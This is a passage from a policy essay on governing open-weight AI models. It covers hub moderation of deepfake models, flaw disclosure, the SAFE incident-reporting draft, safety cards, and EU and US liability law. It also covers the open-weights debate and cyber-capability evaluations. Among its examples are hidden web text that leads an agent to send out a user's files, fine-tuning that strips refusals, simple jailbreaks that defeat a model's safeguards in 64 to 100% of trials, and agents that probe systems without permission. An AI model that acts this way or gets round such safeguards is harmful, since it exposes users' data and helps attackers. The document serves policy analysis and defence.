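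An uploader can gate a model's page, as Meta did with Llama 3, so that people have to accept terms or ask for access. A "Not For All Audiences" label puts a notice in front of the page, which visitors can click through. ConductAtlas warns organisations that the label discloses that content is sensitive but does not verify who is looking at it.

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal problem, and describing it. This opens a public discussion, as the company's *Moderation* explains. Staff can then ask the uploader for changes, stop ranking the model, label it, disable or remove it, or suspend the account, according to the policy text that ConductAtlas reproduces. A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company. If that fails, the EU's Digital Services Act gives them the right to approach a certified dispute settlement body,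 and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith.

In the best-documented removal, Civitai, an image-model site that helped found the Open Model Initiative, changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from Civitai, gave a journalist a spreadsheet of the deleted models. He used it to find about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where other users had reuploaded them. Hugging Face did not respond to his questions, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When the newsletter Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models made for sexual deepfakes, the company removed some but not all of them, according to an update to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake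 porn*.

On these figures, at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest may be on other sites or private computers, but it is probably harder to find. This matters for sexual deepfakes because, as Kapoor and colleagues found, people can make them without any skill. Someone who would use a model that appears in a search may not bother to look for one on an obscure forum, though removal does much less to stop determined criminals.

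Hugging Face does not seem to apply its rules evenly. It removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. If the principle is consent, it should cover both men. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission said it was examining the findings.

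These cases show what was still online when particular people looked, but not what share of complaints succeeds. Models are also harder to moderate than pictures, because moderators can see at a glance what is wrong with a picture but have to run a model to find out what it produces. Someone who uploads a banned model again under a dull name may well escape notice.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

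Suppose a tester finds that hidden text on a web page can make an open model, working as an agent, send its user's files to a stranger. If the fault were in the Linux kernel, the tester would email the maintainers privately, and a public notice would follow the fix. The Linux Foundation (2026) extended this routine in June 2026 by launching Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single process for disclosing faults. Its founding members contribute engineers and money.

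A tester who finds an attack on a model may not know whom to email. The report button on Hugging Face would be a poor choice because it opens a public thread, which would reveal the attack before anyone had a defence. A public thread suited the ownership dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 because reading it didn't help anyone carry out an attack.

If the tester does reach the developer, the software routine works fairly well for this flaw, because a public notice warns the businesses whose files are at risk, who will want the corrected weights. If the flaw is instead that a certain phrasing gets the model to write malware, a notice would also tell criminals which version to keep. Developers may still be right to publish one, since hosts and deployers need to know what to block. But the notice should probably leave out the phrasing, much as the kernel's developers ask reporters to withhold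 code that triggers a bug.

A deployer can make some repairs without changing a faulty model's weights. It can put a filter around the model or cut its agent off from the internet the same day, rather than wait for the developer to retrain the model. These repairs protect only the people who use that deployer's product.

The most developed proposal for sharing such lessons is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat worked on the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. An Nvidia executive compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder, because the harness can log everything the agent does.

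Members of SAFE would have to report an incident if an AI system entered someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts and records of the tools the agent used. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main deadlines:

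- tell affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate;
- report on repairs within 90 days.

A member would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls. For agents that stray into real systems, the draft suggests blocking outgoing network connections by default and automatically stopping an agent when its permitted scope is unclear, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

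These rules would fit the July attack on Hugging Face well. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report such an attack even if its model had mistaken a real system for a simulated one. The rules fit a flaw in open weights much less well. The tester in the example has found a weakness but has not had an incident, and the weakness may not count as a near miss under the draft. A fraudster who runs the model at home also owns the flight recorder, so it is not much help in that case either.

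Companies may also hesitate to report because the draft contains no formal safe harbour, which would protect a company that volunteers damaging details about itself. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but people who have joined an alliance to share information are the least likely to object. A company facing a lawsuit over an incident might object.

### A safety card for the next developer

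A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know what safety training it had and how well that training worked. The usual place to look is the model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card, but only 376 had anything specific to safety and 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The amount of safety documentation depended on who made the model and was almost unrelated to its number of downloads.

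Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers searched for keywords. They counted 256 models whose cards touched on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but their search terms for that category included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would have been counted.

They propose a separate safety card with three main parts. In the first, the developer names the base model and its version, along with any model that influenced the new one without sharing its weights, for instance by generating its training examples or judging its answers. The second records where each stage of the safety training came from, including whether people or another AI system gave the feedback and how much of the AI's feedback people checked. The third describes how the model behaved in tests with direct requests for harmful help,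 indirect requests, role-play and conversations that escalate gradually. Their sample entry reads, in part, "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The developer also states who judged the answers, how many prompts the tests used, and how much effort it took to remove the safeguards, if anyone tried.

A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on clinical notes, for example, might assume without the card that the original refusals had survived. The card would let it repeat the tests and compare the results. If the refusal rate for direct requests fell from 95% to 60%, the hospital would know that fine-tuning had weakened the refusals, and could add a filter or change the training before any patient used the model. If researchers later found a bias in an AI system that had supplied feedback, the hospital could use the ancestry section to check whether its own model had learned from that system.

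Under the template, each card applies to one release. Anyone who alters the model has to update the card and test again, so the hospital could not reuse the old card unchanged. The template also has space for a safety contact and a procedure for reporting faults, which would give the tester with the leaking agent someone to email.

Ancestry records let the hospital trace the models it built on, but they do not give the original developer a list of everyone who built on its model. A hub could compile that list if model cards were machine-readable, and could then warn the makers of every affected derivative. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs pass ancestry information along automatically, but leave the details to future work.

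The card also relies on developers to describe their models honestly. A company that trained on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms will be reluctant to disclose that, and the template lets it answer "unknown" when asked whether it used synthetic data. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. The template also has dozens of fields, so a hub would do better to start with the most downloaded models, whose developers can more often afford the tests.

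### What members of the Open Secure AI Alliance owe

Some organisations that could adopt such practices already belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. When Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, the Linux Foundation listed 37 founding partners, including Microsoft, Hugging Face, IBM, Thinking Machines Lab and the bank Capital One. Eight days later there were more than 120 partners, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, so Nvidia no longer runs it alone.

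So far the Open Secure AI Alliance has mostly delivered tools that its members built themselves. Nvidia published NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for specifying what an agent may do. Mistral released Shieldstral, a model that classifies text and other material as safe or unsafe, under Apache 2.0. Deployers could use tools like these to make the quick repairs that do not require new weights. But some of the listed contributions are older work. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes the Safetensors file format, which Hugging Face had already offered to the PyTorch Foundation, and Nvidia's August list includes industry reports from the internet company Akamai.

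The Alliance also has a political aim. In its founding statement, it urges governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on them. A company can therefore have good reasons to join that are unrelated to repairing its own models.

The Open Secure AI Alliance states no duties for its members. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* invites them to contribute tools or research, work with foundations on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. Joining does not commit a member to testing a model before publishing it, answering reports of flaws or issuing corrected weights. SAFE would create obligations for the companies that joined it, but the Alliance still presents it on its site as a request for comments.

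Important developers are also missing from the Alliance. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, and Nvidia's list of inaugural partners does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, whose open models are among the most capable. Yet the Alliance's founders cite Hugging Face's use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July as a reason for their work. The Alliance's terms would not oblige anyone to fix a serious flaw in GLM-5.2.

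## Who is legally answerable when an open model is misused?

Everyone has legal duties, even if membership of an alliance adds none. When someone commits fraud with an open model, the victims will want to know who else is responsible, because the fraudster may be untraceable or have no money.

Regulators can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody has been hurt, but the fine goes to the state. Under liability law, an injured person can claim compensation. In the EU, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act regulate companies, while the Product Liability Directive covers compensation. In the United States, victims mostly depend on state negligence and product liability law, much of which predates computers.

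### What the AI Act asks of open models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes any model that took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, the usual measure of computing effort) to train and can generate either language or text-based images or video, meaning images or video made from text. The duties fall on the "provider", whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market.

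Under European Commission guidelines (2025), the provider of a model is the developer who uploads it to a hub, not the hub itself. If a consortium publishes a model, the provider is usually its coordinator, which for a project like BigScience would probably have been Hugging Face. A developer can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding the EU market. A firm that then builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4 to people and companies based in the EU may not be a clear enough exclusion, because its terms still let Europeans use products that contain the model.

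Under the EU AI Act, providers of open-source models have fewer duties unless the model poses "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 53*).

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents, including test results, for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documents to firms that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
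| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

The Commission's idea of open source is more lenient about materials than the Open Source Initiative's. A provider must publish the weights and explain the architecture and how to use the model, but does not have to publish the training code. The licence cannot limit people to research or non-commercial use, or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama's licence does require such an agreement, so Meta has to produce the documents.

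The guidelines are also more lenient than the Initiative about misuse. They allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk, if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. BLOOM's ban on exploiting children would probably qualify, but its ban on medical advice would be harder to defend. But the guidelines also say that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and onward distribution, so a developer who chooses a behavioural-use licence cannot be sure of the exemption.

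The provider also can't charge for the model. Offering it only on a website that carries advertising counts as charging, while selling optional support does not.

The exemption rests on the view that open models are already transparent. That is optimistic, given that Chae and colleagues found no safety-specific information in the model cards of about a quarter of the most downloaded models. But even for a closed model below the systemic-risk level, these rules give the provider no general duty to test for misuse. The provider has to document any tests it ran.

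### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the level for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by promising safeguards. This is sensible for open models because users can remove the safeguards.

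Recital 104 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* reproduces, gives the reason for ending the exemption. An open licence and published weights are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse a provider whose model presents a systemic risk. Openness can replace some paperwork because outsiders can examine the model, but it doesn't make the model's abilities less dangerous.

Some of the duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. A provider must protect the model from theft, which is pointless once it has published the weights. It must also keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, although it can't see what most users are doing.

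These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, though a recall would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

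### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who alters another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change took more than a third as much computation as training the original.

For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the larger version of Apertus, takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies parameters by tokens by six. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes would use 1/50,000 of the threshold amount.

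If the developer has not published enough information for anyone to estimate the original figure, the guidelines use the Act's general levels instead, which can change the result a great deal.

| What the modifier knows about the 70-billion-parameter model | Threshold in operations | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion tokens |
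| Original effort unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 79 billion tokens |
| Original effort unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 7.9 trillion tokens |

If the original developer doesn't disclose how much training an ordinary model took, someone who modifies it can become a provider after about a sixtieth of the training. This is awkward because open-source developers are exempt from producing the documents that would normally contain that figure.

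A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

The test measures the amount of training, regardless of its purpose. Someone who removed a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning and published the result would fall far below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the principle behind the test refers to changes in systemic risk as well as in capabilities. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

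Firms that build models into products have separate duties if the product is "high-risk", such as a tool for choosing between job applicants. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the Act's exception for open-source AI systems "surprisingly limited", partly because it excludes high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

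When the rules for high-risk systems apply, a system's provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the weights are open. A university that publishes a general-purpose model for download could therefore get contract requests from several providers it doesn't know.

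### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. It mainly regulates manufacturers, but it also has a category called "open-source software steward" for organisations like the Linux Foundation. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. "Legal person" here excludes individuals, so a volunteer who maintains a project alone can't be a steward.

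Under Article 24 of the Act, a steward must have a written security policy that encourages developers to write secure software and handle vulnerabilities properly. It must cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It must also report severe incidents affecting the systems it provides to developers and, to the extent that it is involved in developing the product, vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can order a steward to correct its failings, but Article 64 exempts it from administrative fines.

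Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that they must give a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Article 24, like most of the Act, does not apply until 11 December 2027, which suggests that stewards have until then to start reporting. The Commission's July 2026 guidance "changes no obligation and no date", according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

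It is unclear whether these rules cover model weights. The Act, as quoted by the law firm BCLP, defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". A developer could argue that weights are only numbers, which a separate program reads much as a music player reads a song. An authority could answer that the weights determine almost everything the program does, and that nobody would call it a language model without them. The Act's definition of open-source software also requires openly shared source code, and weights have no obvious equivalent.

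No court has decided the point. The July guidance has sections on open-source software and stewards, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, but it is not binding, so it could not settle the point either.

The PyTorch Foundation fits the definition of a steward fairly well for vLLM, which is ordinary code that companies use in their products. A foundation that published a model together with the program to run it, and paid for its upkeep, would also have a good argument for being a steward. One that only hosted a weights file would have a weaker argument, because hosting is not sustained support for development. LF AI & Data's role in RWKV is somewhere in between, since the project's founder seems to publish the weights himself. A foundation that sold access to a model might count as a manufacturer and lose its protection from fines.

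Even if weights count as software, the Cyber Resilience Act would do little about deliberate misuse, because it mostly concerns attacks on products. An open model that leaks its user's files when it reads hidden text seems to have a vulnerability in the usual sense, but one that writes a convincing letter for a fraudster is working normally.

### Who pays for a defective product in Europe?

The new Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The manufacturer can't avoid this liability by putting a disclaimer in its terms. Unlike the old directive, which dates from 1985, the new one expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive still governs earlier ones.

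The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a program to a public repository is therefore not liable under it, and in principle neither is a non-profit.

If a toy company builds a volunteer group's free model into a talking doll, and the doll tells a child to drink bleach, the company is liable for the defect in the model and the group is not. The company generally cannot recover the compensation it pays from the group. This seems fair, because the company chose the model, could test it and earns money from the doll. The rule also gives companies a reason to check free components carefully. It probably applies whether or not weights count as software, since a component can be "intangible".

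The position of a company that gives away a model is less certain, because supplying something free can still be a commercial activity. According to the directive's recitals, software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes personal data in return and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Meta has said that Llama gets better as more people use it, which is a commercial benefit but not a price. The courts have yet to decide whether such a benefit is enough to make the supply commercial.

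The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so people who lost their savings to a fraudster's letters could not use it against anyone.

People harmed by the misuse of an open model would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier but withdrew it in 2025, so the rules still vary between the 27 member states.

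### What "as is" means in the United States

Open licences in the United States usually provide a model "as is". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, these words normally exclude implied warranties, the unwritten promises that goods work properly and suit the buyer's purpose. The licences also contain terms meant to exclude liability for damages. If a firm downloads a model and loses money because the model's answers are wrong, the firm has probably accepted that risk.

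The developer can't use its licence terms against someone injured by the firm's product, because that person never accepted the licence or received anything under it. The indemnity in Llama's licence doesn't block the injured person's claim either, and it is worth little to Meta if the user who owes it has disappeared.

### When is someone responsible for another person's crime?

To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. If a criminal used the model to cause the harm, the developer will argue that only the criminal is responsible.

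American courts often accept the argument that a defendant is not liable for harm caused by someone else's crime, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who knows about burglaries and leaves the building's front door broken may be liable when a burglar attacks a tenant. It is difficult to decide how closely the position of an open model's developer resembles the landlord's.

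Courts reached different results in two older cases. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man paid an information broker to find out where a woman worked, then went there and killed her. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that the broker had a duty to take reasonable care in selling such information, because stalking was a foreseeable result. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold handgun manufacturers liable to shooting victims for careless marketing. It reasoned that the link between the companies and the criminals was too remote, and that a duty would have exposed the companies to claims from a very large group of people.

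A developer of open weights looks more like Beretta than the broker, because it publishes to millions of strangers. The broker dealt with one customer and could have asked why he wanted the address. But everyone already understands the dangers of a gun, while a developer may be the only one who knows what its model can do. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model gave novices real help with a weapon, it would have a hard time claiming that the result was unforeseeable.

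Testing can therefore help or hurt a developer in court. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss would be good evidence that the company took care, but a similar study with alarming results would show that a developer knew of the danger. Avoiding tests for that reason would be a mistake, because a court can also ask what a careful developer would have found out. If WizardLM-2 had injured someone, the fact that Microsoft's researchers missed a required test would have helped the victim's case, although breaking an internal rule does not by itself prove negligence.

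The victim also has to prove in court that the release made a difference. The developer can argue that the criminal could have used another model (the marginal-risk argument), and the victim has to rebut this.

Purely financial losses are also difficult to recover, because most US states limit negligence claims between strangers for such losses. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

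A victim might instead claim that the model was a defective product, which in many states means they need not prove carelessness. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge let the product claims go ahead in May 2025, including a claim that Google had supplied a component. The parties later settled without a final ruling. The chatbots ran on a closed model. The developer of an open model could also argue that someone else had substantially altered the product after its release, which is a defence in many states.

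### What have courts said about open weights?

No court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for an injury someone else caused by misusing it. The closest cases deal with users' crimes and copyright.

In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a teenager. They did not charge the companies behind the model. In 2025 the judge dismissed a charge of private possession on constitutional grounds but kept the charges of producing and distributing the images.

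*Andersen v. Stability AI* comes closer to testing a developer's responsibility for what its users do. A group of artists argue that Stability AI encouraged others to infringe their copyrights by distributing Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 a federal judge in California found this plausible enough for the case to continue. He did not rule on whether it was true, and copyright law has its own rules about helping others to break the law. But the decision shows that publishing weights for anyone to download doesn't automatically protect a developer from liability for what users do with them.

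### One fake image, two legal systems

Suppose a company publishes an open image model that refuses to undress real people. The model is below the systemic-risk level and has a permissive licence. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and uploads the new weights to a hub. A small firm runs this version on its website. A customer uploads a photograph of a colleague, makes a fake nude image and posts it online. The colleague becomes ill, and a doctor diagnoses depression.

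If this happens in the EU in 2027, the **customer** will mainly answer under national law on privacy and sexual offences. The AI Act now bans using an AI system to make such images, but its rules for users don't cover private, non-professional activity.

The **firm** is in the worst position. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned anyone from putting a system into service if it is intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The firm chose a model without refusals, so it would need effective filters of its own. A national authority could fine the firm, and the colleague could claim against it under the Product Liability Directive, because a diagnosed illness counts as harm and software that runs on a website counts as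 a product. A breach of the ban would help prove that the product was defective.

The **hobbyist** used far too little computing power to become the model's provider. The new ban applies to AI systems, and model weights alone probably don't count as an AI system until someone adds an interface. The Product Liability Directive does not apply because the hobbyist acted outside any business. The colleague would have to prove under national law that the hobbyist was at fault, which might be possible if the hobbyist had advertised the model for undressing people.

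The original **developer** had to produce a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, neither of which helps the colleague. Even if its release counted as an AI system, the foreseeable-outcome part of the ban does not cover images that require "significant technical modification". Nobody has decided whether an evening of fine-tuning is significant. The developer would have a weaker defence if users could have avoided the model's refusals by rewording a request. The amending law's recitals add that correcting later misuse should take account of how a system is distributed, and they mention open-source releases.

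The **hub**, which is not the provider, is generally not liable under the Digital Services Act for illegal material that users upload until it knows about it, and then it must act quickly. A clear complaint about the hobbyist's page would give it that knowledge. The hub would also face a greater risk of liability if it ran the model for visitors instead of only storing the file.

In the United States, the customer may have committed a federal crime under the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers publishing fake intimate images. Since May 2026, the law has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not require a hub to remove the models that make them.

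The colleague could sue the firm under state law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over content that other people provide, but the firm could not count on that protection because its own system produced the image. The hub has a much better case for protection because the hobbyist supplied the weights, although it is unsettled whether a weights file counts as "information" under that law.

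A negligence claim against the hobbyist would be fairly strong on foreseeability, since removing the refusals made this sort of image easy to produce. But many states restrict claims for emotional harm without physical injury, and a hobbyist may have little money to pay damages. The developer would argue that it had built in refusals, that a stranger removed them and that similar models were already available. It would probably win unless it knew the refusals were useless.

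In both systems, the colleague's best claim for compensation, other than against the customer, is against the firm. If the firm's owners close the website and disappear, the developer and the hub are the most likely to be able to pay, but the colleague's claims against them are among the weakest.

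## Should anyone outside the project be able to stop a release?

The colleague in the last example could claim compensation only after someone had made and posted the image. Someone with a veto over the release could act earlier, by keeping the weights private. In July 2026 American companies and officials began arguing about who, if anyone, should have that power. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, an open model close to the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. It wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep America's lead, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

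In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But by July 2026 he was accusing Moonshot of covert "industrial distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. The Treasury Secretary said sanctions were possible, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

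### The letter of 24 July

Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Much of their case is economic. They argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong open model without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They also say open models lower costs through competition, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they make the Linux Foundation's argument that defenders need capable models and that many testers will find more faults than a few. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but say prohibition is the wrong response.

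The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also want it to leave ordinary distillation unrestricted and use targeted rules against unlawful copying.

They want protections to be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That works for a product the maker can withdraw, but by the time someone has demonstrated harm from an open-weight model, people already have copies that the maker can't take back. The letter is also mainly an argument against prohibiting open models as a group, so someone could agree with nearly all of it and still want a regulator to be able to refuse one especially dangerous model.

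Support grew from 77 signatories by 27 July, by PPC Land's count, to more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which lists EleutherAI and Runway among them. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, even though both mostly sell closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may be more worried about officials dictating which models it can offer. Nvidia's interest is simpler, since it sells the chips these models run on. Replit, another signatory, builds its service on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap.

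### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic, which sells its models and has never published their weights, was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

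Amodei instead wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

He disagrees with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, his example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' evidence comes mostly from software, where a defender can find a flaw and patch it within days. Both could be right about their own field, which is a reason to test for each danger separately.

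Critics were unconvinced. The headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) continues with the claim that the company just wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Mandatory testing is not a ban, but it could become one in practice if only large companies could afford the tests. The exemption for smaller models therefore matters a great deal, as does who sets its limits.

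### How far behind are open models?

If open models trail closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare, because they see a new ability in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no models to sell, tried to measure this delay for hacking. Its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then counted the months between their release dates.

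One of the two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The other kind of test was a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The estimate of four to seven months comes from these results. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

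The assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports the lower figure. It also rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6.

AISI acknowledges several limits to its estimate. It had fewer ranges than separate tasks, and the ranges lacked the active defenders and alarms that a well-protected company would have. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The results apply only to hacking, not to biology.

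The estimate shows how old the closed models were that GLM-5.2 had caught up with, and it can also easily be misread as a forecast. AISI warned that it could not predict how soon open models would match a much larger jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Uneven progress makes any single figure unreliable. When AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder.

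### GLM-5.3

A few weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners would have access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Its product director has said that companies like his need to be open "for people to use our models", so it had a reason not to wait long.

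On 29 September Anthropic published the results of its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months before. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Blanco (2026) summarises the results in *GLM-5.3* and reports that the model produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

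Fasano and colleagues were cautious mainly because the safeguards were weak. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

The 50 successful attacks are more worrying than the comparison of safeguards, because Z.ai can't take that ability back. Stronger refusals would have stopped only casual misuse, and Anthropic can protect its models better largely because it runs them itself.

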